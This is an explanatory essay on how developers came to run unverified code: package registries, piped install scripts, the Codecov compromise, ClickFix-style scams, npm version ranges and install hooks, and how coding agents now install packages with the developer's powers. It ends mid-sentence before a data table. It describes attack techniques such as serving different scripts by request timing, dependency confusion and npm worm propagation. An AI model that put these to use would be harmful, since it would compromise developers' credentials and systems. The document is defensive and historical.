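# How Developers Came to Run Unverified Code, and What AI Agents Inherit

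## What it means to run unverified code

Unverified code is code that someone runs even though nobody on their side has checked where it came from, whether it is the code they wanted, or what is in it. Software developers run such code every working day. They rarely write a program from scratch, and instead build it from packages, which are bundles of code that other people wrote and published. A dependency is a package that a project needs in order to run.

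Developers get packages with a package manager, a program that downloads them from a public server called a registry. Python's package manager is pip and its registry is PyPI; in JavaScript, both are called npm. Anyone can publish to these registries. In *What’s the worst that could happen after npm install?*, Tijhof contrasts npm with older collections, such as the one for Debian Linux, where a central authority reviews what goes in.

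Packages are only one way for unverified code to reach a machine. Developers also paste commands that download a script and immediately run it, and they install browser and editor extensions that later update themselves. More recently, they have begun leaving much of this work to coding agents, which are language models that run commands for them.

### A program has its user's powers

On an ordinary computer, a program's permissions depend mostly on who started it. A program that a developer starts from the command line, including an installer, can read and change the same files the developer can, and it can send data over the network.

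Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, illustrate this with Solitaire. The game needs to draw in its own window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. But it runs with all of the player's authority, so it could search the player's email and sell what it finds without exploiting a bug. Miller and Shapiro contrast this with the principle of least authority, under which a program gets only the rights its task requires.

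The excess comes partly from design, as their comparison of two Unix commands shows. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives `cp` two file names, so the program needs permission to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell (the program that reads typed commands) opens the two files first and passes only those to `cat`. `cat` therefore needs no other rights to the user's files, although Unix gives it all the user's rights anyway.

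A developer's files often include private SSH keys, which give access to other machines. Passwords and access tokens for cloud services are often stored in environment variables, settings that any program the developer starts can read. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes how an attacker put a package on PyPI with the same name as torchtriton, a component of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The package copied the SSH keys and environment variables of anyone who ran the standard installation. Turgeman's *Don't Get Hacked* relays a report from the maintainers of LiteLLM, a Python package for calling language models, that two malicious releases in 2026 searched for environment variables, SSH keys and cloud credentials.

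Varda (2015) concludes in *Is curl|bash insecure?* that Linux users let the software they install act as them, whichever package manager they use. Anyone who objects has to run the software on a separate machine, in a virtual machine or perhaps under a separate user account. Varda recommends this but admits that it is more work than many people want.

### From the command to the running code

Suppose a developer finds the line `pip install SomePackage` in a project's instructions and types it. Someone could check the spelling, or whether this is the package the project needs, but pip accepts any package name that exists.

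Next, according to its manual, pip searches PyPI and any additional server the user has configured, gives none of them priority, and picks the latest version that fits the request. An attack like the one on torchtriton can work because, if a private server and PyPI both offer a package under the same name, pip picks the one with the higher version number, and an attacker can choose a very high number. A check at this point could cover the servers, the age of the chosen release and any reported flaws in it.

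pip then downloads the package. Some packages arrive ready-made, in a format called a wheel, and pip merely unpacks them. Others arrive as source code that pip has to build, and pip's notes on its architecture describe what this commonly involves: running a file named `setup.py` that came with the package. So a stranger's code can run, with the developer's powers, before the installation has finished. pip may even run it just to find out what else the package depends on. A check on the file itself has to come between the download and this step. Code in a wheel first runs when a program loads the package, which may be only seconds later.

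The whole sequence repeats for every direct and indirect dependency of the package, and checking the package's name on the command line covers none of them. Bagmar and Saraf cite a count by Zimmermann and colleagues, who found that installing an average npm package means implicitly trusting 79 third-party packages and 39 maintainers.

npm's equivalent of `setup.py` is the install hook, code inside a package that runs on the user's machine during installation. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, published a disclosure on npm with a blunt summary of what hooks may do: "anything that you can do, the scripts can do." Until recently they ran automatically. Version 12 of npm, the subject of GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), ended that in July 2026, and a dependency's hooks now run only if the user has explicitly allowed them. The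 package's ordinary code still runs as soon as a program loads it.

pip has made no such change. Its maintainers acknowledge in pip's *Secure installs* that by default pip performs no checks against remote tampering, and that installing involves running arbitrary code from packages. Users can refuse source packages and demand stricter checks, but they have to know the options and switch them on.

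### Three questions about a package

Bagmar and Saraf, who tested how coding agents install software, say that every installed package should come from a trusted source, be the one the developer intended, and be a version free of known flaws.

Checking a package's name, source or version reveals little about the other two. A stranger's server can offer a package under the right name. PyPI, which most Python developers trust, also carries `tdqm`, a misspelling of the real package `tqdm`. By Bagmar and Saraf's rough count, the misspelling appears in over 960 requirements files on GitHub, which list Python projects' dependencies. The right package from the right place can also be an old release with published security holes. Bagmar and Saraf searched GitHub for projects that specify such releases and found thousands of repositories per package.

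All three answers can also be yes for a package that steals passwords. The malicious LiteLLM releases were on PyPI under LiteLLM's own name, and no database of known flaws could have listed them until somebody noticed them. Somebody has to read the code or watch it run to learn what it does, and answering the three questions requires neither.

### What the usual safeguards establish

HTTPS verifies that data came from the server named in the address and that nobody altered it on the way. Much respectable software relies on little else. Varda's examples in 2015 were npm and the download pages of Firefox, Rust and Chrome. But HTTPS doesn't show who runs the server or what they have put on it, and it doesn't protect users if an intruder replaces a file on the genuine server. In one test, Bagmar and Saraf offered a package from an untrusted registry at a temporary public address, over valid HTTPS.

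A checksum, or hash, is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file does. The value of checking it depends on where the developer got the fingerprint for comparison. PyPI supplies one with each download, and pip checks the file against it. This catches a damaged file but not an attacker who controls the server, because the attacker can supply a matching fingerprint along with the bad file. A fingerprint stored in the developer's own project is much stronger evidence, because it shows that today's file is identical to the one somebody recorded earlier, though not that the earlier file was harmless. pip has a mode that enforces these local fingerprints. It requires one for every package, including indirect dependencies, because a single unchecked package could let bad code in.

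A signature links a file to a person or organisation rather than to a server. The publisher signs the file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. An intruder who takes over the download server but lacks the private key cannot create a valid signature for a replacement file.

Signing code is difficult because the keys are hard to verify and manage. Varda noted that a user who fetches the public key from the publisher's own server is no safer than with HTTPS alone, and that few people understood the established ways of vouching for keys. Publishers also have to replace keys that thieves may have copied. Varda's company, Sandstorm, planned for this by signing updates with its old keys as well as the new one, so that older installations could switch to the new key. Signatures on old releases stay valid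 even after people discover flaws in the software, so Sandstorm's installer refused any release more than a month old. Python's *PEP 458*, a proposal for signing PyPI's records of its files, divides the signing among several separately stored keys, so that an attacker would have to steal more than one. This protects users against tampering on copies of PyPI and on the network that delivers its files. Signatures do not protect users when the rightful publisher signs something malicious, knowingly or not.

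A pin is a declaration that accepts only one exact version of a dependency. It prevents new releases from being installed unexpectedly, but it also keeps the old release's flaws in place. A pin does not specify which server the package comes from. If two servers offer the pinned version, pip treats the copies as interchangeable, according to its documentation. Developers who want the same file every time also need a locally stored checksum.

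A sandbox limits what code can reach once it runs, for example to certain folders and network addresses, but provides no information about the code itself. It is the nearest thing most developers have to least authority. Anthropic warns users of its coding agent, Claude Code, about two gaps. If the sandbox permits network traffic, the program inside can leak anything it can read. And if the program can write to the project's folder, it can alter code that the developer later runs outside the sandbox.

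### What developers do and what they think they should do

Few developers read a package's code before installing it. When pip's maintainers asked 164 users how often they audit a package before installing it, 134 answered rarely or never and 12 answered frequently or always. One professional developer said of auditing, "I should but I never do." Most participants did think about the security of what they installed.

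A norm is a practice that people in a group follow because others do and expect them to. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) distinguishes descriptive norms, which are what most people do, from injunctive norms, which are what most people approve of. The two can conflict. In one experiment, the researchers left handbills on car windscreens in a hospital parking garage and watched what 139 returning visitors did with them. On a clean floor, 11% dropped the handbill, compared with 41% on a floor the researchers had covered with litter. When visitors had just seen somebody drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, the gap widened to 6% against 54%. The litter showed visitors what others had done there, but it didn't make littering more acceptable.

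In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes a norm of this kind from a shared habit by asking whether people would still do it if they thought others did not. She would brush her teeth whatever other people did, so that is a habit. By this test, the answers from pip's users about installing packages without checking them are mixed. Some said they lacked the time or skill to audit a large package, and they would presumably skip the audit whatever others did. Others relied on a package's popularity or on the community to raise the alarm, so other people's conduct clearly matters to them. Their confidence looks shaky because only 12 of the 164 audit with any regularity, and many of them are therefore relying on people who also leave the checking to others.

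For Bicchieri, a full social norm also requires people to believe that others expect them to conform. The survey shows no sign that anyone expects a colleague not to audit. "Descriptive norm" is therefore the safer term, and under it most of these developers could still believe they should act differently.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, runs commands and edits code in a loop to complete a task. The model itself only produces text. A program around it, called the harness, runs the commands, returns their output to the model, and determines which commands need a person's approval first. In Anthropic's terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model.

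If a developer asks an agent to set up a project, the agent reads the project's instructions, finds the installation command and runs it under the developer's user account. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* tells users, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Unless a sandbox or a permission rule blocks it, the agent and every package it installs can access the developer's keys and passwords.

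Bagmar and Saraf argue that careless installing was survivable because developers had a moment before pressing Enter when they might notice an unfamiliar address or a misspelled name, and that agents remove this moment. It is hard to know how much developers ever caught this way. But when an agent installs packages unattended, any checking has to be done by the model, the harness or the package manager.

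Agents could inherit some of developers' habits from their models' training data, from each project's instructions, or from the default settings of harnesses and package managers. The source of a habit affects whether anyone can change it. npm's new default applies to both people and agents, but a developer who becomes more careful about installing packages may still delegate the task to an agent that is no more careful than before.

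## Piping install scripts into a shell

A piped installer is a command that downloads a script and passes it straight to a shell, such as `curl https://example.com/install.sh | sh`. Here `curl` fetches the file at that address, the vertical bar (the pipe) sends its contents to `sh`, and `sh` runs them as if the developer had typed them. The script goes directly from the server to the developer's machine, without passing through a registry or package manager. Programmers were already objecting to such commands in 2000, but many popular software projects still recommend them.

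### Helix Code's one-line install

In 2000 a start-up called Helix Code was distributing GNOME, a graphical desktop for Linux, and wanted people new to Linux to be able to install it. Its website told them to type `lynx -source http://go-gnome.com/ | sh`. Lynx is a text-only web browser, and the `-source` option makes it print the raw contents of a page. The site also explained which keys produce the pipe symbol.

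Peter W (2000), in *More Helix Code installation problems (go-gnome)*, reported problems with the command on 29 August to Bugtraq, a mailing list for security flaws. The most urgent was a bug in the script, which ran as root, the account with unlimited powers, and wrote to files with predictable names in `/tmp`, where any user of the machine can write. Another user could place a link there in advance under one of those names, and the script would overwrite whatever system file the link pointed to.

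Any installer might have had that bug, but Peter W also objected to the installation method itself. The script travelled over plain HTTP, so anyone controlling part of the network could replace it on the way, and Helix Code did not sign its packages. Users took these risks to save about 30 seconds, and Peter W called newcomers "exactly the folks who should not be taught such risky parlor tricks". Peter W asked the company to drop the command, put its proper installer on an HTTPS server, sign its packages and show people how to check a file's fingerprint.

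Helix Code (2000) answered the same day with a security advisory. It had moved the temporary files to a folder that only root could write to, and it published a checksum for the corrected script, but it kept the piped installer. The checksum was of little use to anyone who followed the website's instructions, because the shell would have run the script before there was a file to check.

Peter W replied sarcastically the next day, offering "bonus points" to anyone who could set up a proxy (a server that relays a network's web traffic) to replace the script only when Lynx requested it. Someone who opened the address in an ordinary browser would see nothing wrong. That evening Peter W posted settings that network administrators could use to block the command, and noted that an attacker could use similar settings to subvert it.

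Welinder (2000) had reported the problems six weeks earlier, and both of the company's founders had acknowledged the report. Another user had filed a "grave bug" about the command in July. In November, someone on a Debian mailing list said they had typed the command and it had worked, but they weren't sure it was the preferred way. Benson (2000) replied, "we have been through this before, don't EVER run anything like that."

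The practice was older than Helix Code. In *go-gnome installer*, Ptacek (2001) remembered people installing IRC, an early chat system, by piping telnet into a shell, and called that "evil". Telnet opens an unencrypted connection to another computer. Ptacek thought the GNOME command was possibly the worst install mechanism of any program available at the time, and bad for both ease of use and security.

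None of these critics reported an attack that had used the command, but users did report more ordinary damage. Valenta (2000) told a GNOME mailing list in May that the installation had run out of memory and failed halfway through, after which GNOME would not start. Valenta, who did not complain about the pipe, reinstalled Linux and ran the same command again without problems.

### How it became the first line of the instructions

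Ten years later, developers of new programming tools were handing out much the same command. In *I want NPM!*, zdzolton (2010) posted a terminal record that shows npm's installation script being downloaded over plain HTTP and piped into `sudo sh`, which runs it as root. Three days later, stouset (2010) posted a similar record for RVM, which manages Ruby versions. In *npm 1.0* (2011), Schlueter announced npm's first full release, and the piped installer was the way to get it. Ptacek had found the method unfriendly to users, but InfoQ's *Node Package Manager* (2011) praised npm's "deceptively simple one-line install".

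Most of these tools exist to install other software, which helps explain why their creators chose a script. A developer cannot install a first package manager with a package manager, and Macs, which many of these developers used, came without one. Similarly, some people expected to install RVM through Ruby's own package manager, but lambda (2011) objected in *On the maintainability of Ruby* that this made little sense for a program that managed Ruby and its packages.

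Homebrew, a package manager for Macs, also gave practical reasons. In November 2010 its wiki recommended a command that downloaded a script and passed it to Ruby instead of a shell (Homebrew, 2010). The script made many checks and changed as few permissions as possible, so that people could use Homebrew without root access. Its developers had thought about untrusted code and warned users against running other projects' huge build files as root. But their own command included curl's `-k` option, which turns off the check that the server is genuine and so removes most of the benefit of HTTPS.

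In an early description in *Homebrew*, Howell left out `-k` and promised that the script would ask for confirmation before doing anything. But the confirmation prompt is part of the script, so an attacker who replaced the script could omit it.

The instructions for nvm, which manages versions of the JavaScript runtime Node.js, show how the default changed. In April 2010 its author told users to clone the repository, which downloads a complete copy of the project. In December 2012 a contributor added the heading "Manual install" above that advice. By version 0.2.0, the instructions, titled *Node Version Manager*, listed a piped installer first. A tutorial in Node Weekly later gave nvm's command as the "easy way", immediately followed by a warning never to run a script from a remote server without checking it.

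In 2015 the developers of the programming language Rust noted that people mostly ran its installer directly from the web, and they gave a command that ran it as root. The script checked the fingerprints of the files it downloaded, and their signatures if the user had the right software, but nothing in the command checked the script itself. By then the practice was common enough to have its own blog. Atomic Object's *The Security Spectrum of curl* quotes the blog as a collection of "People telling people to execute arbitrary code over the network."

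Publishers fixed some of the problems that critics had raised in 2000. Rust still recommends a piped installer, but the command now requires HTTPS and no longer requests root access. RVM's instructions include importing its signing keys before installation. npm's developers eventually had npm included in Node.js, explaining that "a one-line install is one too many". They recommended that anyone who still wanted the script inspect every program they run.

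### The case for the pipe

In 2015, Kenton Varda defended piping install scripts into a shell, at a time when some people were boasting that they had dismissed Varda's project, Sandstorm, when they saw its installation command. The dismissals stung because Sandstorm was a security product that ran every app in a sandbox. Varda replied that the pipe only makes it obvious what powers any installed software already has, and that most package managers also run a package's scripts, often as root. People also install Linux from a file downloaded over HTTPS without anyone getting angry about it.

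Varda's other reason was that Linux distributions use different package formats, and maintaining and testing half a dozen of them would have slowed a small team whose software was still changing quickly. Varda promised to provide conventional packages once Sandstorm was stable. Varda also agreed with critics who wanted signatures, and on the day of the post Sandstorm added instructions for verifying the installer with its developers' keys.

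Atomic Object compares piped installers with the traditional way to install Unix software, which is to download an archive of source code, run its `configure` script and build the program. That method exposes the user to the same attacks on the connection unless the user reads all the code first, which the company considers unrealistic. Some defenders of piped installers go further and see no security difference at all. They argue that a person who is about to run a vendor's program has no reason to fear the vendor's installation script, which is often in the same public repository and much shorter than a typical `configure` file. They still prefer a signed package where one exists, but their complaints about the scripts are practical, such as where the files go and how to remove them.

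These arguments are sound if the vendor is dishonest, because it could put the malicious code in the program itself. They are weaker if an intruder has taken over an honest vendor's server, or if something goes wrong during the download.

A shell runs the commands in a piped script as they arrive. If the connection drops, the shell may run only half the installation, or half a command. For example, a command to delete `/usr/local/old-version` could be cut short and delete `/usr/local`. Publishers can prevent this by putting everything inside a function and calling it on the last line, so that an incomplete script does nothing. *The curl*, a 2026 post on the security of these commands, recommends this, and several large projects already do it.

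The server can also send different people different scripts, so a developer who first checks the address in a browser could read a harmless script and then run a malicious one. The server can choose the script by the name of the program making the request, as Peter W suggested, or use a timing trick that a security blog demonstrated in 2016. In the timing trick, the script starts with a command that waits a few seconds. The shell stops reading during the wait, which stalls the download, and when the server detects the stall it sends a malicious ending. An intruder who wants to stay unnoticed might use such tricks, though defenders are right that a vendor has no need for them.

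A script piped into a shell usually leaves no copy after it runs, so a developer who later learns that the server was compromised at the time cannot check what it sent them. A signed package repository gives users files whose fingerprints are on a signed list. Users can compare their copies, and if one finds a problem, the others have evidence that their copies have it too. Varda's comparison with the Firefox download page is fairly accurate, since that server could also send different users different files, but a downloaded installer stays on the disk until somebody deletes it. Saving the script to a file before running it also keeps a copy, and takes only one more command.

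### The Codecov compromise

In 2021 an attacker gained control of the Bash Uploader, a script that thousands of companies fetched in this way. It came from Codecov, whose service reports how much of a program's code its tests exercise, and customers used it to send Codecov their results. Their continuous integration (CI) systems, the servers that build and test each change to a program, fetched the script from Codecov's website and ran it. CI systems often hold passwords and access tokens in environment variables.

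According to Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021), the attacker found a key left in an intermediate layer of one of Codecov's public Docker images, which are ready-made software bundles built in layers. The key gave access to the Google cloud storage from which Codecov served its uploader script, and the attacker used it to alter the script.

The alteration was a single line that sent the address of the customer's code repository and all the environment variables to the attacker's server. It ran silently, timed out after half a second and ignored any failure, so a customer's tests would continue normally even if the theft failed. Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) reports 108 separate windows between 31 January and 1 April in which the malicious version was live. Anyone who inspected the script between those windows would have seen the genuine version.

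HTTPS gave no protection because the script did come from Codecov. On the morning of 1 April, a customer calculated the fingerprint of the downloaded uploader and found that it differed from the one Codecov published on GitHub. The check worked because the stolen key gave access only to the cloud storage, not to the fingerprint on GitHub.

The check had been available throughout, but for two months nobody else reported a problem. Codecov admitted that it had never properly documented how to run the check. Even the Python developers' test systems were still running the script without validating it four weeks after the discovery, as Stinner (2021) pointed out in *Code coverage on the CI*.

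Codecov advised customers who had not compared fingerprints to replace every credential in their CI environments. It also told those who had kept a copy of the script to search it for the added line. Customers whose systems had piped each download into a shell had no copy to search. Many may never have typed the command, since Codecov's add-ons for GitHub and two other CI services used the same uploader.

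*Codecov Ditches Bash Uploader for a NodeJS Executable*, a reposted news article, reports that Codecov had over 29,000 customers and that investigators claimed the attackers entered hundreds of customers' networks. HashiCorp, Rapid7 and Mercari were among the companies that disclosed some impact. Twilio said it had lost a limited number of email addresses, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

Codecov concluded that piping curl into a shell is "incredibly convenient" but full of security problems, and replaced the uploader with a signed program whose fingerprint customers can check. The pipe was only partly to blame, since a CI system that saved the script to a file each time and ran it unchecked would have leaked the same passwords. The attacker benefited mainly from customers fetching the newest version on every run and running it without checking it.

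### Piped installers in 2026

Developers install coding agents with the same kind of command. In October 2025, Anthropic still labelled the piped installer for Claude Code a beta and treated npm as the traditional method. By September 2026, Anthropic's *Advanced setup* listed `curl -fsSL https://claude.ai/install.sh | bash` as the recommended method. OpenAI also lists a piped installer first for its coding agent, Codex, ahead of npm and Homebrew. The installer's Windows command also makes PowerShell, the Windows shell, bypass its usual restrictions on running scripts.

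Varda's argument about cost does not apply to Anthropic, which already maintains signed repositories for three Linux package managers and also supports Homebrew, npm and Windows' own package manager. The version installed by the piped script updates itself in the background, while most of the others leave updating to the user by default. Anthropic also publishes a signed list of fingerprints for each release. A user can check the installed program against it in four steps, starting with importing Anthropic's public key. As with Codecov's checksum, the check only happens if the user knows about it and takes the trouble to do it.

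The web page that displays the command is another weak point, which *The curl* argues most critics have overlooked. Companies often load other firms' advertising and analytics code on these pages. Anyone who controls that code can change the displayed command, or leave it alone and put a different one on the clipboard when the reader copies it, in which case reading the command on the screen does not help. The post advises publishers to keep all outside code off the installation page and to provide signatures whose key reaches users by a separate route.

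Piped installers also make real attacks harder to spot. The same post gives security teams a search for downloads that go straight into a shell and a list of hosts to exempt, including Docker's and Rust's. While testing the search in a customer's environment, the post's author found a malicious command that someone had been tricked into running.

### Scams that ask people to paste a command

Criminals exploit people's willingness to paste commands they do not understand. In a ClickFix scam, a web page tells visitors that something is broken, or that they must prove they are human, and gives them a command to run that installs malware. Help Net Security's *Apple counters ClickFix attacks with macOS Terminal warning* traces the name to the fake "Fix It" prompts and says the scam began on Windows before spreading to Macs. The University of Florida's *ClickFix Attacks* reports that cases linked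 to phishing emails quadrupled between May 2024 and May 2025. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, was also seeing more reports when it published *Week 8* in February 2026.

A ClickFix scammer has to invent a reason for the victim to paste a command, unless the victim is trying to install a developer tool whose real instructions already call for it. In March 2026 Push Security's *InstallFix* described near-perfect copies of Claude Code's installation page, which criminals promoted through Google ads to people searching for the program. The copies differed only in their commands, which installed software that steals saved passwords and login sessions. On some of the copies, clicking anything else led to the genuine site, so a victim could carry on without noticing.

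A month later, *InstallFix* (Walton, 2026) reported that this technique accounted for 13% of the malware incidents that the security company Expel saw in March. Expel and its sources found 46 such pages. Both companies sell protection against these attacks, and Expel's percentage covers only the incidents it observed, but they independently report the same campaign.

According to Push Security, the security of piped installers comes down to trusting the domain. That trust can be misplaced when the domain also hosts content from its users. In an earlier campaign, criminals used Claude's document-publishing feature to post malicious terminal commands on claude.ai, which also serves Claude Code's real installer. Those pages received more than 15,000 views before they were removed.

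Official advice still doesn't reflect how developers install software. The NCSC told the Swiss public that "a website would never legitimately ask someone to manually enter system commands." This is sensible advice for most people, but Rust, Anthropic and OpenAI all tell users to enter such commands in their recommended install instructions.

Apple added a warning to the Mac's Terminal program in March 2026, in an update that MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) identifies as macOS 26.4. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* explains that the alert, "Possible malware, Paste blocked", appears when someone who does not regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website, a chat agent or an email. The user can still choose "Paste Anyway". Walton doubts that the alert will be enough against the fake Claude Code pages,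 since developers are among Terminal's intended users. Someone who uses Terminal every day can paste a command from one of those pages without seeing the alert, although a separate check blocks malware that macOS already recognises.

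## Version ranges and code that runs on install

A developer who pipes a script into a shell gets whatever the server holds at that moment. Packages from a registry have version numbers, so a developer could install the same code every time. But most npm projects accept a range of versions, and a fresh installation picks up the newest release in that range. Until July 2026, npm also ran the new release's install hooks automatically. With both defaults, a bad release could run on many machines before anyone on those machines had used the program it belonged to.

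### How npm chooses a version

npm expects packages to follow semantic versioning, a convention that gives each release three numbers, such as 1.4.2. Authors raise the last number (the patch version) for a bug fix and the middle number (the minor version) for a new feature that leaves existing uses working. They raise the first number (the major version) for a change that could break programs that rely on the package. npm does not test whether a release follows the convention, so users have to take the author's word for it.

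A project lists its dependencies in a file called `package.json`. Suppose a developer has added three packages, here given invented names, when each was at version 1.4.2:

```
"dependencies": {
  "red":   "^1.4.2",
  "green": "~1.4.2",
  "blue":  "1.4.2"
}
```

The caret (`^`) accepts any version from 1.4.2 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. The tilde (`~`) accepts only new patch versions, so it stops short of 1.5.0. The bare number is a pin. Now suppose that the author of each package publishes 1.4.3, then 1.5.0, then 2.0.0. Without a lockfile, a fresh installation after each release gives these versions:

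| Declaration | After 1.4.3 | After 1.5.0 | After 2.0.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `red`, caret | 1.4.3 | 1.5.0 | 1.5.0 |
| `green`, tilde | 1.4.3 | 1.4.3 | 1.4.3 |
| `blue`, pin | 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 | 1.4.2 |

`red` has changed twice without the developer editing anything. A coding agent that runs the same command gets the same versions. Malicious code in 1.4.3 would reach both `red` and `green`, but in 1.5.0 it would reach only `red`. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) points out that attackers often disguise their code as a patch release for this reason.

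The developer's pin on `blue` fixes only the version of `blue`. If `blue` depends on `^3.0.0` of a fourth package, npm installs the newest 3.x release of that package.

Semantic versioning does not guarantee compatibility between releases below version 1.0.0, and the caret is stricter for them. NodeSource's *Semver*, a guide from 2014, explains that `^0.1.3` accepts only versions below 0.2.0, and `^0.0.3` accepts only 0.0.3. One developer called the special case "very counter-intuitive and rage-inducing". The rule affected most of the registry, since about 82% of its roughly 94,000 packages had not yet reached 1.0.0.

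### How the caret became the default

When a developer adds a package, npm can write the declaration into `package.json` automatically. For two and a half years, it put a tilde before the version. npm's developers introduced the caret in August 2013 and made it the default in February 2014, with npm 1.4.3.

The caret was meant to get bug fixes to more people. Authors often fix a bug only in their next minor version, without repairing the previous one. A project using a tilde would never receive that fix. NodeSource warned that the caret required more trust in authors, and that Node.js developers had not been particularly good at following semantic versioning. Many had kept their packages below 1.0.0 and used the middle number for breaking changes.

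The first widespread breakage occurred because older copies of npm could not parse the new caret symbol. People with Node.js 0.8 began to see the error "No compatible version found" as more packages in the registry used carets. Anyone who preferred the tilde could restore it as the default with `npm config set save-prefix '~'`.

At first, npm saved a declaration only if the developer asked it to. Version 5, released in 2017, made this automatic, according to npm's *v5.0.0* release notes. Since then, installing a package by name has also added a caret range to the project, unless the developer has changed the settings.

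In January 2022 the developer of colors, a popular package, deliberately published a broken release, and projects with caret ranges installed it. Within days, npm's developers discussed a contributor's proposal to write exact versions by default. According to meeting notes from npm (2022), Jordan Harband, who maintains many npm packages, agreed that the problem was real but thought exact versions would cause others. Darcy Clarke of npm's own team said, "we probably won't ever do this". Others at the meeting suggested better documentation.

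The proposal was still on the agenda three weeks later, but the notes of that meeting, also from npm (2022), contain no discussion of it. GitHub, which now owns npm, changed three installation defaults with npm 12 in July 2026. *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (GitHub, 2026) lists all three, and the caret is not one of them.

### What a lockfile fixes in place

npm 5 also began to create a lockfile, `package-lock.json`, automatically. Before that, developers who wanted one had to run a separate command, `npm shrinkwrap`. In the example above, suppose the developer first installs `red` when 1.4.3 is the newest release and shares the lockfile with the rest of the project. A colleague who installs the project after 1.5.0 comes out still gets 1.4.3. The same is true for every indirect dependency, including the one that the pin on `blue` could not control. The ranges matter again only when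 someone updates a dependency, adds one or regenerates the lockfile.

Many projects lack this protection. A study by He and colleagues found that only 44% of the GitHub repositories it examined included a lockfile. Lockfiles are also hard to read or edit by hand, so a developer who updates one may accept dozens of new package versions without looking at them.

The lockfile doesn't protect other people's projects, because npm ignores the author's `package-lock.json` when someone installs a package. Users of a command-line tool therefore get the newest dependency versions that the tool's ranges allow, even if its author tested different ones. People who installed Amazon's aws-cdk tool in January 2022 received the sabotaged release of colors in this way.

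### Code that runs during installation

An install hook can be a single line in a package's `package.json`, such as `"postinstall": "node setup.js"`, which makes npm run `setup.js` after installing the package. A `preinstall` hook runs before installation. Package authors use hooks to compile code or to download a prebuilt program for the user's machine.

Few packages need install hooks. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) puts the share of packages that have them at 2.2%. But if hooks were spread evenly across the registry, a project with 500 dependencies would include about 11 packages with hooks.

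Without an install hook, malicious code in a package runs only when a program loads it. That may happen only on a particular server or in a rarely used feature, and a test or a reviewer might catch the code first. An install hook runs during installation, on the developer's machine or on a CI server, so deleting the package a minute later is too late to stop it.

In January 2016 Sam Saccone told npm how someone could use these features to build a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself. *npm hydra worm disclosure* describes three conditions that made this possible: version ranges accepted new releases automatically, developers stayed logged in to npm until they chose to log out, and almost everyone used the same registry.

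The worm would start when somebody tricked a package owner into installing an infected package. Its hook would publish a new package under the owner's name, add that package as a dependency to everything else the owner maintained, and release new versions of those packages as bug fixes. Projects with caret or tilde ranges would then install the worm, and any package owners among their developers would spread it further. Saccone's example was PhoneGap, a tool for building mobile apps, which had 463 dependencies that 276 npm accounts could update. A mistake by any of those account holders could have infected PhoneGap.

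Saccone also thought installing a package was exactly as risky as piping curl into bash, although most developers considered it safer. Four days after receiving the report, npm confirmed that hooks worked as intended and said it did not plan to change them for the time being.

When the report became public in March, npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability* argued that the usefulness of install hooks outweighed the risk of worms. It said that a malicious package could do the same harm once a program loaded it, and that guaranteeing new software was safe would require inspecting it by hand, which would be prohibitively expensive. npm's formal statement, in CERT/CC's *npm Affected* (2016), added that many other package managers also relied on hooks. If a worm appeared, npm planned to halt all publishing and then withdraw the infected versions. Users who disagreed could turn hooks off.

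These were reasonable points about what hooks were for, but they did not address the speed that worried Saccone. Code that runs when a program loads it can also steal a publishing token, but a worm that uses hooks reaches its next victim as soon as they install the package. The security company Snyk took a middle position in *How to prevent malicious packages* (2016), describing the hooks as "an insecure default" more than a vulnerability.

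According to *How to build an npm worm*, an attacker in 2018 published a version of eslint-scope, a package with 59 million downloads, containing a worm that tried to spread to other npm authors. A bug in the script stopped the worm and led people to report it immediately.

At the January 2022 meeting where they dismissed the caret proposal, participants also discussed a proposal to run hooks only with the user's permission. That change came four and a half years later. Clarke had expected a wait of a few years, because authors needed time to find other ways to distribute compiled programs.

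### Why many developers prefer ranges

Version ranges can let in fixes as well as malicious releases. If version 1.2.1 of a package closes a security hole in 1.2.0, a project that accepts a range can receive the fix at the next fresh installation or update. A project pinned to 1.2.0 stays on that version until somebody edits the number.

Developers often don't update their pins. Bagmar and Saraf counted roughly 519,000 repositories with pins to recent releases of just 20 npm packages that had known flaws. Old pins are also common in Maven, a Java package manager that pins by default. *On the Freshness of Pinned Dependencies in Maven* (2025) found that 10% of library upgrades could have fixed security flaws if the developers had pinned the latest available dependencies when they published. These findings support updating pins promptly, but they also show how much work a version range saves.

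Pins also cause practical problems. Two packages may require different versions of a third, and someone then has to resolve the conflict or keep both copies. He and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which most npm developers favoured ranges based on semantic versioning. The developers regarded a pin as a "smell", programmers' slang for a sign of a deeper problem. In their experience, a pin was usually a compromise that would create more work for them later.

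Security specialists tend to see it differently. In a 2023 study also cited by He et al., Ladisa and colleagues asked 17 experts and 134 software developers about defences against supply-chain attacks. Pinning ranked among the top three for usefulness relative to cost. The two surveys covered different dangers, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Many flaws in old releases are hard to exploit, so an outdated package may never cause harm, while a malicious release can do damage as soon as it runs.

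Developers have been moving towards pinned versions, though ranges remain the most common choice. A study by He and colleagues examined past versions of `package.json` files and found that ranges became more common for years, until the trend reversed around 2020. The researchers suspect that publicity about supply-chain attacks caused the shift. The timing fits, but their data cover only what developers declared, not why.

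### Does pinning reduce exposure?

To measure what pinning achieves, He and colleagues compared the `package.json` files of 10,000 popular npm packages and 10,000 GitHub repositories that used npm with copies that had the carets and tildes removed. They used an undocumented npm option, which installs packages as if on a past date, to work out which versions each original and each copy would have received on 12 September 2022 and on four later dates at 90-day intervals. They assumed that nobody edited the files in the meantime.

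The averages across all five dates, counting only the dependencies that a finished program needs, were:

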